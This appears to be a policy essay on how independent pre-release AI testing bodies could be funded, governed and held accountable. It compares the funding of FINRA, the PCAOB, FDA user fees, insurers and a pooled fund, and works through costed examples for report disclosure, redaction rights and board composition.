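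FINRA returned $50 million to its members in 2025 and $100 million in March 2026, after heavy trading brought in more money than expected. It also budgeted about 10% less for operating expenses in 2026 than in 2025, and attributes the cut to a reorganisation and greater efficiency. Those explanations may be right, but according to Kahn, Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. Compulsory fees stop a single broker from punishing FINRA, but brokers as a group can still press for a cheaper and gentler regulator.

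The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is funded mainly by those companies rather than by the auditors. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that listed companies pay $280.3 million of the 2026 levy and brokers pay $25.7 million. An equivalent in AI would charge the large businesses that buy frontier models. This charge would be harder to collect than one on five developers, but customers would have more interest than developers in a strict test.

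The board's main vulnerability is the SEC, which must approve its budget every year and, unlike accounting firms, has the power to force cuts. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying the levy "functions as a tax". Under pressure from the SEC, the board cut its budget by 9.4% for 2026, to $362.1 million. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the board expected to lose 47 of its 864 posts during the year. According to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026), the board set its 2027 budget at $350 million in November, about 12% below the 2025 figure.

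**Drug makers.** A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug pays a fee whether or not the agency approves it. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* (2026) lists the fee for an application with clinical data as $4,600,753. The company also pays a yearly programme fee of $416,857 for an approved product. The yearly fee gives the agency a slight financial reason to approve drugs, and a yearly charge on each AI model on sale would have the same flaw.

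The FDA sets its application fee by dividing the revenue it needs by the number of applications it expects. It bases that number on a ten-year average, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). AI testing bodies don't have ten years of data, so their forecasts would be much worse.

The best-known criticism of drug fees is that they put pressure on the FDA to decide quickly. In return for the fees, the FDA agrees with the industry on target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed the analysis. A fee that bought an AI developer a decision within 30 days could create similar pressure.

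### A pooled fund and a split

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at spending levels at the time. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

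Evaluators working with a single company would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. The plan could also penalise companies that retaliated. These details make the plan more like the Gujarat package, although it lacks random assignment and re-checks.

Contributions would apparently be voluntary, so a developer that disliked the fund's choice of evaluator could stop paying. The fund would therefore still have reason to avoid offending its largest contributor. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for setting contributions. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might spend more on AI than a rival that builds data centres, yet pay less into the fund, unless rent counted too.

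Nguyen and colleagues propose that only funders outside the industry pay for specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as the RAND research institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the evaluations.

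The testing body in the earlier example needs neutral funding for its 12 people working on standards, audit and law. At $350,000 each, they would cost about $4 million a year, which a government or a few foundations could afford. The 60 testers would cost $21 million a year, and the plan is less clear about who would pay for them. Some industry money would probably reach the evaluators through the contracts for funding and access that Nguyen and colleagues want developers to sign.

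Specifications and equipment are not entirely separate, because the available equipment affects what evaluators test. A standard might require them to test whether a model can deceive its users, but if developers had paid only for equipment to test hacking, most evaluators would test hacking. The neutral body would therefore need at least some money to build the tools that industry chose not to build.

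Another option is a compulsory levy on the industry. Listed companies must pay one to fund the US body that writes their accounting rules, and the SEC reviews the charge every year, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026) describes. A levy would give AI standards a steadier income than donations, but the public might reasonably trust it less than money from outside the industry.

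### Insurers

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that developers would have to buy liability insurance, and insurers would assess the risk with their own capital at stake. The first of Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜVs, had a similar incentive. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded it after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. It both inspected boilers and insured them, so its inspectors' mistakes cost it money.

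An insurer would lose money by being too lenient, whereas an evaluator paid by the developer may lose money by being too strict. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. If a policy covered losses up to $1 billion, the insurer would have no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster costing $2 billion and one costing $200 billion. It would also ignore harms for which no court would hold the developer liable.

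Insurers set boiler premiums using records of many explosions, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will reward independent testing with lower premiums, but warn that AI risks may be global and affect many policyholders at once. One response is to limit private cover and have the industry share losses above the limit. US nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each power plant and jointly pay for damage above that, up to a legal limit. A similar scheme for five AI developers would give each a strong interest in its rivals' safety, although one bad accident could ruin several of them.

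### What the testing body would cost

The body in the earlier example examines 24 models a year with 123 to 130 staff. The table adds the costs the staffing estimate left out. The new figures are assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter most.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, benefits and running costs | About $350,000 per person | $45 million |
| Computing | $500,000 per test, plus $3 million for building and checking tests | $15 million |
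| Secure facilities | Isolated computers, guarded rooms and space for classified work | $10 million |
| Outside experts | $300,000 per test, plus four trials with human participants at $700,000 each | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$80 million** |

The computing figure is based on five difficult tasks per model, with 100 attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt. At $10 per million tokens, the total of 50 billion would cost $500,000. A developer could supply the computing for free, but could then limit it when the results looked bad. The expert figure covers ten specialists working for 15 days at $2,000 a day.

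The cost of secure facilities is the least certain item, and doubling it would raise the total from $80 million to $90 million. Paying the specialists at METR's rates would add about $22 million in salaries to the original $80 million, for a total of just over $100 million. That is still far less than FINRA's operating budget of $1.2 billion. With a total of $80 million, the 24 tests would cost an average of $3.3 million each, less than the fee for a new drug application.

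### Dividing the bill

Suppose that three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, must share the $80 million. Each pays according to this formula:

Charge = $80 million × (*w* × share of revenue + (1 − *w*) × share of tests)

The weight *w* can be anything from 0 to 1. At 1, only revenue counts. At 0, only the number of tests counts.

| Developer | Revenue | Tests | Revenue only | 80% revenue | 50% revenue | Tests only |
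|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $60 billion | 10 | $60.0 million | $54.7 million | $46.7 million | $33.3 million |
| Birch | $18 billion | 8 | $18.0 million | $19.7 million | $22.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Cedar | $2 billion | 6 | $2.0 million | $5.6 million | $11.0 million | $20.0 million |

If fees depended only on revenue, each company would pay 0.1% of its revenue. If they depended only on tests, Cedar would pay 1% of its revenue and Alder less than 0.06%, which would favour the largest developer.

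The weight also determines how much a developer pays to submit one more model. If the total stayed at $80 million and Cedar submitted a seventh model, its bill would rise by:

- nothing if only revenue counted
- $0.5 million with a weight of 80% on revenue
- $1.2 million with a weight of 50%
- $2.4 million if only tests counted

To avoid a $2.4 million fee, Cedar might call the new model an update to an old one or combine two releases. In a voluntary scheme, it could choose not to submit the model. If testing were free, developers could crowd the queue with minor versions.

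An extra test would cost the body about $0.8 million in computing and outside experts. With a weight of 80%, Cedar would pay somewhat less than that, which seems about right for a scheme meant to encourage developers to submit their models. Re-tests after a fix should be free, or developers would have a reason to leave flaws unfixed.

No plausible fee would deter Alder from submitting too many models. Even if fees depended only on the number of tests, an extra test would cost it $1.9 million, against revenue of $60 billion. The body would therefore have to limit the number of minor versions it accepted. Delay also matters more than the fee to a large company. Alder earns about $5 billion a month, so postponing a popular product by a few weeks could cost it far more than the test.

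Basing fees on revenue also has problems. A company like Google earns most of its money from other products and could argue for years about how much of its income comes from AI. A developer that gives its model away would pay very little, but it would have no financial reason to avoid the test.

Relying on revenue also makes the fund depend heavily on one company. If revenue had a weight of 80%, Alder would provide 68% of the budget. If payment were voluntary, Alder could threaten to leave and withdraw $54.7 million. Basing fees only on tests would reduce that figure to $33.3 million, but it would discourage Cedar. A legal duty to pay would resolve this conflict, because a large contributor that cannot leave has much less power over the fund.

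### Protection against sudden cuts

A testing body whose income fell suddenly would lose staff who might take years to replace. Per-test fees alone are the least stable source of income. If the fee were $3.3 million and developers submitted 18 models instead of 24, the body would be about $20 million short, although most of its costs would stay the same.

A reserve gives the body time to adjust. FINRA aims to hold at least a year's spending in reserve, which it can use to cover losses or delay fee rises. It got its original reserve by selling the Nasdaq stock market. Investments produced $222.2 million of its $252.8 million net income in 2025 (*2025 Annual Financial Report*, 2026). An AI body has no stock exchange to sell, so to save $80 million over five years it would have to raise its charges by a fifth. With the 80% weighting, Cedar would pay about $1.1 million more a year.

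The law could specify when the reserve was too small or too large. US fees for reviewing animal drugs already work this way. According to Lachman Consultants, US law adjusts the yearly total for inflation and workload and, since 2025, for the size of the operating reserve, which can raise or lower the fees. An automatic rule would give developers less room to demand refunds when they disliked the body's findings.

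Multi-year funding commitments help a testing body plan its hiring. FINRA's current fee increases run from 2025 to 2029, and it delayed most of the rise until 2026 so that firms could prepare. Developers could commit by contract to several years of funding, but a company in financial trouble might break the contract just when it was most tempted to cut corners on safety.

Putting the charge in law gives stronger protection, but may not shield it from federal spending cuts. Companies pay the accounting board's levy, yet the White House budget office decided that automatic cuts apply to it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows that the board had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. It got back the $22.8 million it had held back the year before, so the cuts mostly delay its spending. A law for an AI body could exempt the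 levy from such cuts.

Drug fees have two further weaknesses. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the current period ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The FDA also needs Congress's permission each year to collect and spend the money. When government funding lapsed in October 2025, the agency could not accept new applications that required a fee. If a shutdown similarly stopped an AI testing body's work, the law would need to pause the body's deadlines too, or developers could release untested models.

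Congress can fund an agency without yearly budget votes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve up to a limit set in law, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The following year Congress cut the limit by almost half. A testing body's founding law could delay any reduction in its levy for two years to give it time to respond, although a later Congress could repeal the delay too.

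## How the bodies answer to the public

Even when a testing body is well funded, the public may learn that a model passed its tests without learning which version the evaluators had, what they left out or who approved the wording. Brundage and colleagues add that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

### What a report should include

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible. The AI Security Institute's summary of this advice lists exceptions, such as sensitive datasets on weapons or hacking and details of attacks that get round safeguards.

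Most readers will never repeat a test. To decide how far to trust one, they need the following information.

| What the report should include | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Access: model versions, safeguards on or off, records and staff | Whether the model was harmless or its filters were hiding a danger |
| Time: dates of access to each version | Whether evaluators tested what the public received |
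| Funding: fees, free computing and other business with the developer | Whether the developer could punish the evaluator |
| Methods: tasks, tools, number of attempts and treatment of cheating | Whether another team would get the same result |
| Uncertainty: ranges, failed tests and risks nobody tested | How close the model came to the danger threshold |
| Disagreements: among evaluators, and with the developer | Whether the conclusion was a compromise |
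| Right of review: what the developer could change or block, and what it did | Whether a missing finding was ever there |

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely, which shows why methods matter. If METR had published only the lowest estimate, the model would have looked weaker than it may be, and readers would have thought the measurement much more certain than it was.

Testing institutes have discussed a common template for these reports, but the AI Security Institute says it is still an open question how flexible the template should be. A fixed first page followed by free text might work best. Readers could quickly compare access and funding, and virologists could describe their experiments without having to use a form designed for hacking tests.

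### What evaluators could publish

The list of evaluations that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each entry "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR's 2025 tests of two DeepSeek models have the second label. Anyone can download those models, so METR did not need permission to test them or to publish. The labels are useful, but "Partnership" can mean either that a developer supplied free access or that it could block a conclusion.

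OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. OpenAI also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had taken out, but he did so in an online discussion, where few readers of the report would have found it. METR had removed details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to take his word for that, but the list shows them what kind of material is missing.

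METR considers the review reasonable because it lets developers share technical details safely. METR could also freely publish anything based only on public information. It supports trying out evaluations this way before anyone sets up formal oversight. This reasoning is fair for an experiment but weak for a test that decides whether a model goes on sale.

Developers usually set confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers in individual contracts that the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues. OpenAI says it is sharing more about the terms for its own testers. Readers can't tell from a general description whether one evaluator accepted stricter terms than another, so evaluators should publish the relevant clauses with their reports.

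System cards report outside testers' findings second-hand. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a collection of developers' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI named its outside testers and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. Another developer preferred not to name the organisations that had evaluated its models, so readers could not check their independence. SecureBio published its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which readers can compare with OpenAI's system card.

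### Secrets and vetoes

A developer has good reason to keep passwords, source code, customer data and working attacks out of a public report. A right to redact these details still lets the evaluator publish its conclusion, whereas a veto lets the developer suppress it. But if the contract treats everything non-public as secret, the developer can also use redaction to block any conclusion that depends on such material. An evaluator with deeper access then has more findings that it may be unable to publish. Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team separate the two rights more clearly by allowing redactions but no veto.

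A good contract would list the categories of information the developer can remove from the evaluator's report and require the evaluator to mark each redaction with its category. It would also name a neutral person to settle disputes and set a deadline for the developer's review. Without a deadline, the developer could delay publication until it had replaced the model. The evaluator should be free to tell readers when a redaction has weakened the support for a conclusion.

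Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the company and the evaluator still disagree, the evaluator could print the company's objection beside the finding. The company could still press for gentler wording in private, but the two would have less to negotiate about.

### One finding for three audiences

Nguyen and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, which gives the public, the developer and the government different versions of the same finding. Suppose evaluators find that Kestrel, the invented model with strong biology skills, can guide an amateur through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The public would learn that Kestrel poses a high biological risk and that its safeguards are inadequate. The developer would get the questions and answers to help it fix the safeguards. Officials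 would also get a comparison with secret intelligence on weapons programmes, which would not be published because it would reveal what the government knows.

The public would have to trust a rating it could not check. The developer might have a similar problem if the crucial evidence were classified and none of its engineers had clearance, because it would know that Kestrel had failed but not why.

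Secrecy also tends to spread, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security designations come to cover more when nobody defines them. Officials may lose their jobs for releasing a dangerous detail but rarely suffer for classifying a harmless one. A whole report may become secret because it quotes one secret paragraph. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told a House hearing that the government might be overclassifying about half the time. An agency can also withhold information without classifying it, as CAISSI did when it stopped publishing its research.

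Nguyen and colleagues would define the tiers before the first classified finding. A 2009 US executive order on classification offers further limits. It barred officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment, and required them to set a date for declassifying anything they did classify. A testing law could keep the rating and the report's first page public unless a named official gave a written reason for withholding them, valid for a few months. A reviewer with clearance could publish a yearly count of withheld findings.

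### Who sits on the board

Existing boards differ in who their members are and who appoints them. One unusual example is the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people can post on its platforms.

| Board | Members | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | More public than industry governors | Brokerage firms elect some industry governors; the board fills the public seats | The SEC, for serious misconduct |
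| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Five, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified accountants | The SEC | The SEC |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outside experts from several regions | Meta helped to choose the first members; the board now helps to choose new ones | Its trustees, but not because of a decision on content |
| Hassabis's plan | An independent majority, with industry, government and open-source seats | Not specified | Not specified |
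| Nguyen and colleagues' plan | Includes allied governments and public-interest groups | Not specified | Not specified |

A seat's title may not show whether its holder is independent of industry. Hassabis wants the independent majority to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to Axios. Yann LeCun has won it, but he worked for Meta until 2025 and then founded his own AI company. An open-source seat could go to a volunteer programmer or to a large company that gives its models away to undercut its rivals. The open letter *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, which concerns corporate climate standards, warns that loosely defined categories can hide how much influence commercial interests have. It also proposes that industry have no say in choosing the non-industry members.

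If a government agency chooses a body's members, it may also remove them when the administration changes. The SEC removed the chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in June 2021, less than five months after a new president took office. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that overseers should control their own membership and have money that the company can't take back. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board. A board that picks its own members can become insular, although fixed terms without reappointment would help.

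The two also want overseers to make binding decisions. Meta's board can overturn the company's decision on a single post, but it has less power over general policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech, and the board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily. An AI board would be just as weak if it could correct individual reports but developers controlled the standards.

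Nguyen and colleagues describe "composition drift", in which the public members of a board like FINRA's gradually acquire new conflicts of interest and the board pays less attention to the public. On a board with eight independent members and seven from industry, if one independent member regularly voted with industry, developers would win every close vote by eight to seven, though the board would still list eight independent members. That member need not be corrupt. They might have joined an investment fund that owns AI shares, or run a university laboratory that relies on free computing from a developer.

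Absences can also leave independent members outnumbered. If each independent member missed one meeting in ten, while the industry members, whose employers pay them to attend, never missed any, industry would have the majority at nearly one meeting in five. Requiring a majority of the independent members for every decision would solve this. Members may also stop qualifying as independent over time, which requires a different safeguard, such as a yearly check by an outsider. Public-interest members also need pay, staff and access to confidential papers, or they will have to rely on what the industry members tell them.

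### Checks on the evaluator

Someone should inspect the evaluators too. After the accidents in outside hacking tests, OpenAI announced a review of its own approach, but developers should not be the only ones who inspect the people judging their models. The US accounting board inspects audit firms and publishes the faults it finds in particular audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems in that time. This gives firms a strong reason to improve, though clients may hire a firm without knowing its weaknesses. AI evaluators might need a deadline of weeks, because developers release new models so often.

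If only developers can appeal, evaluators may become lenient, because developers will challenge only decisions to fail a model. A board's public members or a second evaluator should therefore be able to request a review of a pass. For the same reason, a second body that repeats only some tests should concentrate on models that passed.

With a public record of missed risks, people could judge whether an evaluator's confidence was justified. The record would need to separate the evaluator's mistakes from failures caused by later changes, such as a new attack that no one could have tried at the time. The evaluator could attach dated predictions to each report, for example that no outside team will break a certain safeguard within three months. If it examined 24 models a year, made ten such predictions about each and gave every one a 90% chance of being right, about 24 of the 240 should turn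 out wrong. If 60 did, the evaluator would have been far too confident. A different organisation should investigate the serious misses, as in American aviation, where a separate safety board investigates crashes and can criticise the agency that approved the aircraft.

Staff may know about a suppressed finding long before anyone else. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects some developer employees who report serious dangers, but an evaluator's staff don't work for the developer and may have to rely on other laws. The EU's whistleblower rules also cover people who work for a company's contractors. Whatever legal protection applies, confidentiality agreements should let evaluators take a serious concern to a regulator.

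Companies also need a reason to report their own mistakes. Australia's review of the OpenAI incident recommended exploring protection for people who report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not address limits on how officials could use the information in companies' incident reports. American aviation solved part of this problem in 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential safety reports that the regulator generally does not use to punish the people who file them.

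Legislators can question evaluators and developers in public. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members have also formed a cross-party AI safety caucus, which intends to assess the causes of incidents as they happen. But a caucus can't compel anyone to testify, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work. If responsibility stays divided, the NSA will mostly answer to the intelligence committees, which do much of their work in private, and other committees will oversee CAISSI. A private body would be even harder to examine. FINRA, for example, is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a law creating an AI equivalent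 would have to give the public a separate right to see its documents.

Publishing a failed test achieves little if the developer can ignore it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing needs a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix the problems. Under the draft Great American AI Act, auditors could tell a developer what it should do differently, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* found nothing in the text to make the developer comply. Yoshino and Lemos propose a modest alternative in which companies would respond publicly even to nonbinding recommendations. A developer could still reject the advice, but it would have to give its reasons publicly before anyone was harmed.

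### Which harms to test for

Most plans for pre-release testing focus on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Supporters of this narrow scope argue that a small staff should start with irreversible harms that could kill many people. A clear remit also makes it easier to decide when to block a model. Privacy and discrimination already have laws and regulators, and a testing body that took up unemployment or bias could quickly lose the support of one political party. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A testing body with a broad remit and the power to block models could face similar pressure to police the political slant of their answers.

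Nguyen and colleagues reply that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They want protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. In a 2025 Pew survey, 64% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. This polling shows strong demand for oversight, but not which harms people had in mind.

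Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. Their proposed audits would also cover addiction to AI and cases where AI encourages self-harm. These harms may kill one person at a time, but they can affect any of a product's hundreds of millions of users.

Evaluators can measure discrimination and privacy risks, which weakens the argument that catastrophic risks are the measurable ones. They can test for discrimination by giving a model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and test privacy by trying to extract personal details from the training data. Both tests would probably give clearer results than any current test of whether a model would escape human control. A 30-day test can't measure a model's effect on jobs, which depends on how employers use the model over several years. Government statisticians are better placed to study that.

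The body could have the power to block a model only over catastrophic risks, but still have to publish test results on privacy, discrimination and self-harm. Reserving 10% of the earlier example's $80 million budget for these tests could pay for about 23 people. Without a reserved share, managers short of staff would probably move those people to the tests with legal deadlines. The body should also publish a separate rating for each kind of harm, so that a good privacy score could not offset weak protection against bioweapons.
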